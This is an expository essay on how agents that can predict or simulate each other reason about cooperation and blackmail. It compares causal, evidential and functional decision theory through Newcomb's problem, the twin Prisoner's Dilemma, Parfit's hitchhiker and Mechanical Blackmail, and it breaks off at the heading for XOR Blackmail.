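# Deterrence and cooperation among agents that can predict or simulate each other's decisions

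## Games, predictors and the two standard decision theories

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. In its standard models, each player predicts the others' choices from their interests and options alone. Real agents sometimes have better evidence. Firms and governments that deliberate in public show their reasoning in advance, and a computer program may be open to inspection or exist in many copies. An agent with such evidence can act on what another agent *would* do, even in situations that never arise. A blackmailer who foresees a refusal gains nothing by sending the threat. Two parties who can foresee each other's responses may cooperate in cases where, under the standard analysis, both would refuse.

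A *predictor* is any party that accurately forecasts an agent's choice, by any method, and acts on the forecast. *Simulation* is prediction by running a copy or model of the agent's decision procedure and reading its output.

Mutual prediction raises two questions. The first is about outcomes, and asks what harm agents who predict each other can deter, and what cooperation they can sustain, that ordinary agents cannot. The second is about rationality. If agents who reason in one way reliably end up richer than agents who reason in another, does that settle which way of reasoning is right? One can accept that a certain kind of agent does well among predictors and still hold that it chooses irrationally.

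### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case for cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, held apart, whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the version below, from Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), each player either cooperates, which adds 3 to the other's payoff, or defects, which adds 1 to its own. The players choose once, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

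| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns Row 1 more in both cases, because Row's choice affects only that 1, and Column decides whether Row gets the other 3. A choice *strictly dominates* another if it does better whatever the other players do. Row can follow this argument knowing only its own payoffs, without assuming that Column is rational.

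A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Each player therefore gets 1 in equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, where each gets 3.

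Repeating the game is the best-known way to sustain cooperation. Players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely, and who care enough about future payoffs, can punish a defection by defecting in later rounds. But some games are played only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. Cooperation in these games needs a basis other than future interaction.

### Threats, promises and commitment

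Letting one player move second does not by itself lead to cooperation. Suppose Column promises to cooperate if Row does, and Row then moves first, with Column watching. If Row cooperates, Column gets 3 by keeping the promise and 4 by breaking it. Row expects Column to break it, which would leave Row with 0, so Row defects. Column then defects too, and each gets 1. David Hume described the same problem with two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one who received help first would have no reason to repay it, so they work alone and both lose their harvests.

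Threats have a similar weakness. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) described deterrence as persuading a potential enemy that his own interest lies in avoiding some course of action. A country's threat to defend its own territory is easy to believe, because everyone can see that it would want to carry the threat out. As Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a government has to work to make others believe that it would fight abroad at great loss to itself. The difficult cases are threats that would also hurt the threatener, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour or ramming a car that does not give way. Once the other side defies such a threat, the threat has failed, and carrying it out only adds a loss. An opponent who expects the threatener to follow its interests at that moment will ignore the threat.

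Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard to rule out such threats. Suppose North can either leave things as they are or make a grab at East's expense, and East can answer a grab with retaliation that ruins both. It is a Nash equilibrium for North to hold back and East to plan to retaliate, because North would lose by grabbing and East loses nothing by a plan it never has to carry out. Game theorists therefore often demand *subgame perfection*, which rules out East's plan by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

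Schelling's remedy was commitment, which means binding one's later choice in a way that other parties can observe or predict. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse to pay it. If the seller knows this and has made no commitment of his own, he can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by removing some of his own options. However, the seller may find the third person and pay him to call off the bet, and a commitment that the seller never learns of achieves nothing. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists changing future payoffs and manipulating risk, as well as reducing one's own freedom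 of action, as ways to gain credibility.

Deterrence usually requires an agent to commit to a *policy*, a rule for what it does in each situation it might observe, rather than to a single act. East has to bind itself to retaliate after a grab and otherwise do nothing. If it bound itself to the ruinous move whatever North did, North would have no reason to hold back. East's promise to do nothing if there is no grab can be as hard to make believable as its threat. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding, unless the prisoner commits some disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him. In the dilemma above, Column could solve its problem by binding itself to copy Row's move. Row would then get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting,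 so it would cooperate and both would get 3.

The philosopher David Gauthier called agents *transparent* when others can see their intentions, but an agent may still drop a visible intention once it would gain by doing so. Someone who can predict the agent's eventual choice doesn't have to worry about this. If Column will reciprocate cooperation, an accurate predictor in Row's place will cooperate without a bet, contract or hostage. But Column chooses after Row has moved, and gets 3 for cooperating or 4 for defecting. Is it rational to give up the extra 1?

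### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a purer form of that puzzle, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and the predictor's accuracy.

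| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act. One-boxing is a strong sign that the opaque box is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, which is $11,000, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, and at these stakes she would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

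*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both choices. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor predicted this choice.

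One-boxers point to that result, since the agent's only aim is money and people who take one box get far more of it. Defenders of two-boxing answer that one-boxers are rich because of what the predictor put in front of them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are richer on average than those in economy, though nobody gets rich by flying business class. I find another argument in the same book harder to dismiss than this comparison.

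A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to get as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque box was empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, but an EDT agent goes against it.

Oddly, EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the agent pays $100,000. An EDT agent who sees the contents will take both boxes whatever she sees, and taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty. By the calculation above, she expects $11,000 if she refuses to pay and $890,000 if she pays, so she pays.

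According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists may agree that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, while doing so can still influence the forecast. They hold only that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place. Both sides see the value of commitment, but they disagree about what an agent should do if it reaches the moment of choice without one. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

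The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem, though some later writers disagree. In the payoff table above, the 3 a player gains if the other cooperates corresponds to the million, and the 1 she gains by defecting corresponds to the thousand. Let *r* be the probability that the two players choose alike. For an EDT agent, cooperation is worth 3*r* and defection 4 − 3*r*, so she cooperates when *r* is above two thirds. A CDT agent defects at any value of *r*, even against an exact copy of herself, because her choice does not cause her copy's choice.

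### Ways of predicting another agent

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes her prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that she might use a mental model of the agent, notes on paper or a computer simulation. The method may not matter much for an isolated choice between boxes, but it matters a great deal when two agents try to predict each other.

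Running a copy of the other agent is the most direct way to predict it, but if each of two programs begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. Reading the other's code without running it avoids the loop. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it to a *program game*, where programs read each other before they act, will cooperate, but cooperation fails if the two texts differ at all. A program can instead look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which lets it cooperate with opponents that are written differently.

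An agent can use its similarity to another agent to forecast that agent's choice without inspecting it. Two systems trained by the same method on similar data will probably choose alike, so each can treat its own leanings as evidence about the other. This evidence shows that their choices will probably match, but it doesn't settle what those choices will be until one of the agents decides.

A merely statistical sign is weaker still. The standard example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking does no harm, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining a sure sign of its absence, the expected values under EDT would be $990,000 for abstaining and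 $11,000 for smoking, the same as in Newcomb's problem. A simple EDT agent therefore abstains, although abstaining does not reduce her risk of cancer. The CDT agent smokes. Refined versions of EDT can also recommend smoking, but those versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares show how the predictor differs from the lesion by imagining a CDT agent who is offered a binding commitment in each case. She would eagerly commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes a forecast, because the commitment would cause the box to be full. She would refuse to commit to not smoking, however early the offer came, because it would not improve her chance of survival. The predictor's forecast tracks what the agent will decide, while the lesion does not. *Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as an alternative to both standard theories, starts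 from that difference.

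## How functional decision theory reasons about being predicted

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. A CDT agent asks instead which of her physical acts would cause the best outcome, and an EDT agent asks which act would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an action. Her brain computes this function, and a predictor's model of her or the brain of another person who thinks as she does may compute it too. The FDT agent chooses as if she were fixing the function's output in all of these places at once.

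FDT recommends acts, as causal and evidential decision theory do, and the agent does not choose which function to have. FDT differs from the other two theories in what the agent imagines changing when she compares her options.

### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too. Even if their designs differ, they compute the same sum. Two processes have this relation, called *subjunctive dependence*, when their behaviour depends on the output of the same function.

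A calculator made by humans would agree with one built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, so the agreement doesn't depend on a common cause, even though most calculators share a history. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) therefore describes the identical results as having logical rather than causal reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays depends on it in both ways, because she would write something else if it displayed something else. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

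The relation is weaker, but still holds, if a cosmic ray flips a digit in one calculator or a predictor works from a rough model of the agent. The predictor also doesn't have to run a copy of the agent's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks the agent up in a reliable appointment book. The entry still depends on her decision procedure, since it would have been different if the procedure had returned a different output.

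The same paper describes a predictor to whom this does not apply. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction about a blue-eyed agent would be the same whatever her decision function returned, so an FDT agent with blue eyes takes both boxes. FDT doesn't favour one-boxing in every problem that resembles Newcomb's. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a concrete version and argues that the complaint that CDT agents end up poor would count equally against FDT there.

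### The formulas for CDT and FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares express both theories using the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node stands for a variable, such as the agent's act or the contents of a box, and an arrow from one node to another means the first variable influences the second. The operation do(*X* = *v*) sets the variable *X* to the value *v*, recalculates everything downstream of *X*, and leaves the rest unchanged.

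Let *P* be the agent's probabilities, *G* her graph, *x* what she has observed, and *V* the value of the outcome to her. For each available act *a*, she works out an expected value E, and she then takes the act for which it is highest:

CDT: E[ *V* | do(*Act* = *a*), *Obs* = *x* ]

FDT: E[ *V* | do(*FDT*(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*) ]

The CDT and FDT formulas differ in which node the agent intervenes on. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the difference in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." A CDT agent intervenes on *Act*, her physical action. Her earlier reasoning is upstream of that node, so the intervention changes neither that reasoning nor any forecast made from it. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, which is upstream of both her act and an accurate forecast of it.

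CDT and FDT also differ in how the agent handles an observation. When a CDT agent sees *x*, she discards every possibility in which she would not have seen it and compares her acts within those that remain. In the FDT formula, *x* appears only as an input to the agent's decision function, and it determines which node she intervenes on, namely the one for the function's output on *x*. She keeps the possibilities in which she never sees *x*, so when she asks what her function should return on that input, she counts the output's effects on a predictor who considers the question in advance.

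An agent can use a variable for the output of a calculation before she knows its value, just as a person can write *n* for 6288 + 1048 before adding the numbers. FDT's formula can therefore contain FDT's own name, even though this may look circular.

All three theories give the same advice when the agent's act causes every correlation between that act and the rest of the world. Their advice differs when something else produces the correlation, and FDT's advice then depends on which arrows the graph contains. FDT takes this graph as given. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for logical arrows, and they called this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) also stipulates the dependence, by including in each decision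 problem a function from the agent's policy to the policies of her predictors and copies. Logical arrows are hard to infer partly because "if this function returned something else" is a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible, and there is no settled account of how to evaluate one.

Several earlier writers had reached parts of this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) and Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), among others. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in August 2009, Wei Dai proposed that an agent choose its program's output by considering the consequences everywhere that program, or a logically equivalent one, runs. Dai also dropped the explicit step of updating on evidence. His approach became *updateless decision theory*, which, according to LessWrong's *Updateless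 Decision Theory*, selects the policy that is best according to the beliefs the agent held before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but the choice of version matters only in certain problems with several agents. The philosopher Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, defended one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to think the agent's decision is a separate event from her act and can cause both the act and the forecast. This requires her to have been committed to one-boxing all along, even if she discovers it only when standing in front of the boxes. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

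### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know this. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

A CDT agent defects even against an exact copy of herself, so she and her twin get 1 each. An FDT agent recognises that she and her twin are working through the same reasoning, so they will reach the same conclusion. She gets 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, so she cooperates, and so does her twin. Her choice doesn't depend on altruism, since she considers only her own payoff.

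The other player may be less similar than that. Let *q* be the probability that the other player's choice comes from the same function as the agent's. Otherwise it comes from some unrelated process, which leads to cooperation with probability *c* whatever the agent's function returns. The expected payoffs are then:

Cooperate: 3*q* + 3*c*(1 − *q*)

Defect: 1 + 3*c*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the same in both lines because an unrelated player is equally likely to cooperate with cooperators and defectors. By cooperating, the agent gives up 1 for certain in return for a chance *q* of gaining 3, so cooperation is better when 3*q* is greater than 1, or *q* is greater than one third.

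This threshold is equivalent to a minimum accuracy. If the unrelated process is as likely to lead to cooperation as to defection, it matches the agent's choice half the time, and the probability of a match is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, or (1 + *q*)/2. When *q* is one third, the players match two thirds of the time. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives a general form of this threshold for EDT. The predictor's average accuracy must exceed (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the small prize divided by the large one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma here *k* is 1/3, and in Newcomb's problem it is 1/1,000, which gives the 50.05% mentioned earlier. Even a poor replica of the agent can therefore be accurate enough for EDT to recommend cooperation, though Lewis thought it rational to defect against a perfect one.

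FDT and EDT share this threshold but count different matches towards it. Suppose an organiser pairs players by temperament, so that they choose alike 80% of the time, although neither player's reasoning bears on the other's. A simple EDT agent cooperates, because 80% is more than two thirds. For an FDT agent, *q* is zero, so she defects.

Two agents who know that they both follow FDT will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* explains that they do so because each is in effect choosing for both. The same reasoning extends to groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. A CDT agent votes only if she expects the other nine to vote. An FDT agent in a group of FDT agents votes because she recognises that the others will reason as she does.

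The cognitive scientist Hofstadter had made a similar argument in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote that if reasoning alone determines an answer, everyone must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Rational players in a symmetric game will therefore either all cooperate or all defect, and each of them does better if all cooperate. He called players *superrational* if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too. He thought they should cooperate even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on the table.

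Hofstadter also tried the game on twenty friends. Each sent him a single choice, which he played against the choices of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. To his dismay, fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

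Some of the six cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to report that he had defected. But even if all six had been computing the same function, they would have done better if it had returned "defect", since everyone would then have received $19. Superrational cooperation needs enough players who reason alike, and an FDT agent who knew that the other fourteen players would defect would have defected too.

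### Newcomb's problem

In an FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of her decision function to both her act and the predictor's forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box. To evaluate one-boxing, she sets the output to "one box", which makes the opaque box full with probability 0.99 and gives an expected value of $990,000. Setting the output to "two boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01 and the expected value to $11,000, so she takes one box. A CDT agent takes both boxes because she intervenes on the act rather than on the function's output, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

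FDT gives the same figures as EDT because the entire correlation between act and forecast runs through the decision function. In the smoking lesion problem, the correlation between smoking and cancer does not run through that function, so an FDT agent draws an arrow from the function's output to her act but none to the cancer. Her calculated risk of cancer is the same with either choice, so she smokes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and smoke, but FDT recommends doing both.

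Once the agent has concluded that she will take one box, she is 99% sure that the opaque box is full, but she still doesn't take the other $1,000. To evaluate taking both boxes, she imagines her decision function returning "two boxes" for these same inputs, in which case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her reasoning to supposing that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, in which case one should also expect elliptic curves to have different properties.

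A causal decision theorist will answer that taking both boxes is better whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument requires changing the agent's act while holding the output of her decision function fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we hold fixed the link between the forecast and her choice, rather than the forecast itself, switching to two boxes makes her worse off. On their view, each decision theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between the theories.

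### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In the twin dilemma and in Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same advice as EDT. Its advice differs from that of both standard theories in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift into the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her survival at $1,000,000.

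A CDT agent who has reached the city gains nothing by paying, so she does not pay. An EDT agent does not pay either, because she is already safe and losing $1,000 would only be bad news. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver can tell, and almost always leaves them there.

Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the larger-prize box only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. If we count the $1,000 that the hitchhiker already has in the bank, the two problems have identical payoffs:

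| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes | Agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the lift and pays | Sees both boxes full and leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gets the lift and does not pay | Sees both boxes full and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Stays in the desert | Sees one box empty and takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. CDT and EDT agents both condition on what they see, compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and would take both. The predictor foresees this, so these agents very rarely see two full boxes.

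An FDT agent asks what her decision function should return when she sees that both boxes are full. If it returns "leave the $1,000", a predictor who is right 99% of the time will fill the million-dollar box with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. If it returns "take both", that box is full only when the predictor errs, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see that the other box is full. She pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker for the same reason.

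The predictor can be much less accurate than this. If the predictor is right with probability *p* about both kinds of agent, giving up the $1,000 has the higher expected value whenever *p* exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.025%. This threshold is slightly lower than in the ordinary Newcomb problem because the agent here gives up the $1,000 only when the predictor has already helped it.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, yet the most common view of the transparent boxes is that one should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the framing. The money is vivid in the box story, while death in the desert is vivid in the hitchhiker story. A hitchhiker who does not pay also betrays someone who saved her life.

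### The arguments for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the visible $1,000 behind. They begin the argument from precommitment with the point, accepted by all sides, that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes. They then argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Binding oneself takes foresight and may use up resources, whereas an FDT agent simply acts as she would have bound herself to act. The same disposition leads her to refuse to pay certain blackmailers.

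Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct decision theory should recommend its own use. If an agent can modify herself, CDT recommends that she stop following it in future problems of this kind but keep following it in any already under way. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and consider such inconsistency over time rational.

The argument from the value of information relies on the standard economic claim that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent would pay to keep the contents of the opaque box hidden, and would also pay for a blindfold before she came to the transparent boxes. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind with or without a blindfold, so she has no reason to pay for one.

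The argument from utility is that FDT agents get more of what they want. They almost always see a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT almost always see an empty one. Supporters of all three theories could agree that it would be good news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if parents had reason to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from their children. They think the other two arguments get their force from this one. They also claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides.

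Because philosophers' intuitions about Newcomb's problem are so divided, *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues from other cases. In one, devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, an agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting in the city he predicted. He predicts her choices perfectly. She values her life at $1,000 and can travel to Aleppo for free. A stranger offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1, and Death can do no better than chance at predicting how it will land.

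A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. If she thinks he is in Damascus with probability *d*, going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × *d* and staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*). At least one of these is $500 or more. Letting the coin decide is worth $500 minus its $1 price, or $499, so she turns it down and dies. An FDT agent values either city at $0, because Death will be in whichever one her function selects. The coin is worth $499 to her, so she buys it and has an even chance of surviving. An EDT agent would also buy it, and Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend doing so too.

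## Deterring blackmail by predictably refusing to pay

Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) listed four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. He can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational, if necessary by being irrational. But if the blackmailer can predict his target, she can deter him by predictably refusing to pay, even if she fully believes the threat.

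### Mechanical Blackmail

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by sending him $1,000 within 24 hours. He starts the program, which also sends her a blackmail letter, only if he predicts that she would pay after receiving the letter. He can predict this perfectly, for example by simulating her.

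The blackmailer does not have to convince the agent that he would hurt himself to punish her, because the program runs whether or not he still wants it to. Once the letter has arrived, paying would cause a CDT agent to lose $1,000 and refusing would cause her to lose $1,000,000, so she pays. An EDT agent would rather learn that she had paid than that she had refused, so she pays too. The blackmailer foresees this and can safely threaten both of them. Either agent would pay to bind herself to refuse if she could do so before he made his forecast.

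An FDT agent asks what her decision function should return when given a blackmail letter. If it returns "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter, and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he never starts the program and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, for the same reason she leaves the visible $1,000 behind in the transparent boxes problem.

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends this agent a letter. A fallible one occasionally does, and she still refuses to pay, provided that he errs rarely enough. When a letter arrives, she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. She refuses because she also weighs the far more likely case in which he correctly predicts her refusal and sends no letter.

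The LessWrong essay *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* argues that she should stop counting that case once she has the letter, because the blackmailer did threaten her and refusing only makes her poorer. One commenter replied that she would do best to commit to refusing and then pay if a letter came anyway, but that nobody can do both. If she would pay, she was never committed, and an accurate blackmailer would have noticed. This explains why people who refuse get few letters, but it doesn't settle whether refusing is rational for the rare agent who gets one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it clearly is not.

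*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar case in which an artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code threatens to release a virus that would cost him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million. CDT needs only a small change to handle this case. The agent can choose a policy as though it had not yet seen the virus, and the best policy is to refuse.

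That change is not enough in a variant called Retro Blackmail. The researcher obtains the agent's original code, and the agent can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He uses that code to predict what the agent will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect the copy he is studying. If it expects the copy to leave itself unchanged, it expects the virus to arrive and would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, such an agent might even pay $49 million to avoid becoming one that refuses. An FDT agent recognises that the copy will reach the same conclusion, so it refuses and the researcher leaves it alone.

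### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Let *d* be the demand and *D* the damage to the target. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, and also threatens people who would refuse with probability *e*, by mistake. Someone who would pay loses *d*. Someone who would refuse loses *D* with probability *e*, which comes to *e* × *D* on average. Refusing is therefore better when

*e* × *D* < *d*, or equivalently *e* < *d*/*D*.

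In Mechanical Blackmail, *d*/*D* is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, so the agent should refuse if the chance of a mistaken threat is below 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two numerical examples. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses. They write that she pays if the rate is 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so by their own reasoning she should refuse. They appear to have meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost $1,100.

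If the blackmailer also overlooks some of the people who would pay, threatening them only with probability *a*, those people lose *a* × *d* on average, and the condition for refusing to be worthwhile becomes *e*/*a* < *d*/*D*. At these stakes, that means people who would pay must receive threats more than a thousand times as often as people who would refuse. The transparent boxes problem required far less accuracy because the agent there gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, whereas here she risks $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

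Suppose the target pays with probability *q*. The blackmailer gains *d* if she pays and loses *C* if she doesn't, so the threat is profitable on average only if *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *d*). In Mechanical Blackmail this threshold is 1,000,000/1,001,000, so he must be about 99.9% sure that she will pay.

Both thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. The table assumes that the threatener threatens everyone who would pay and always punishes a refusal.

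| Case | Demand | Damage to target | Cost to threatener | Target should refuse if mistaken threats are rarer than | Threatener profits if the chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Stock-market agent | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 10% | 33.3% |

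The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail is easy to deter because he risks a thousand times what he hopes to gain. Alice risks only half of what she hopes to gain, so she can profit on average even if Bob is more likely to refuse than to pay.

The target can also limit how much she loses when a blackmailer threatens her by mistake. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that she refuse at random, just often enough to make blackmail unprofitable. If she refuses 0.1% of the time, the blackmailer gains $999 on average from her payments and loses $1,000 on average from her refusals, so he expects to lose $1 by threatening her. If he threatens her anyway, she loses $1,999 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose if she always refused. This works only if he can predict the odds to within a fraction of a percent but cannot predict the random draw. A blackmailer who could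 predict the draw would threaten her only in the 99.9% of cases when she was going to pay.

### XOR Blackmail

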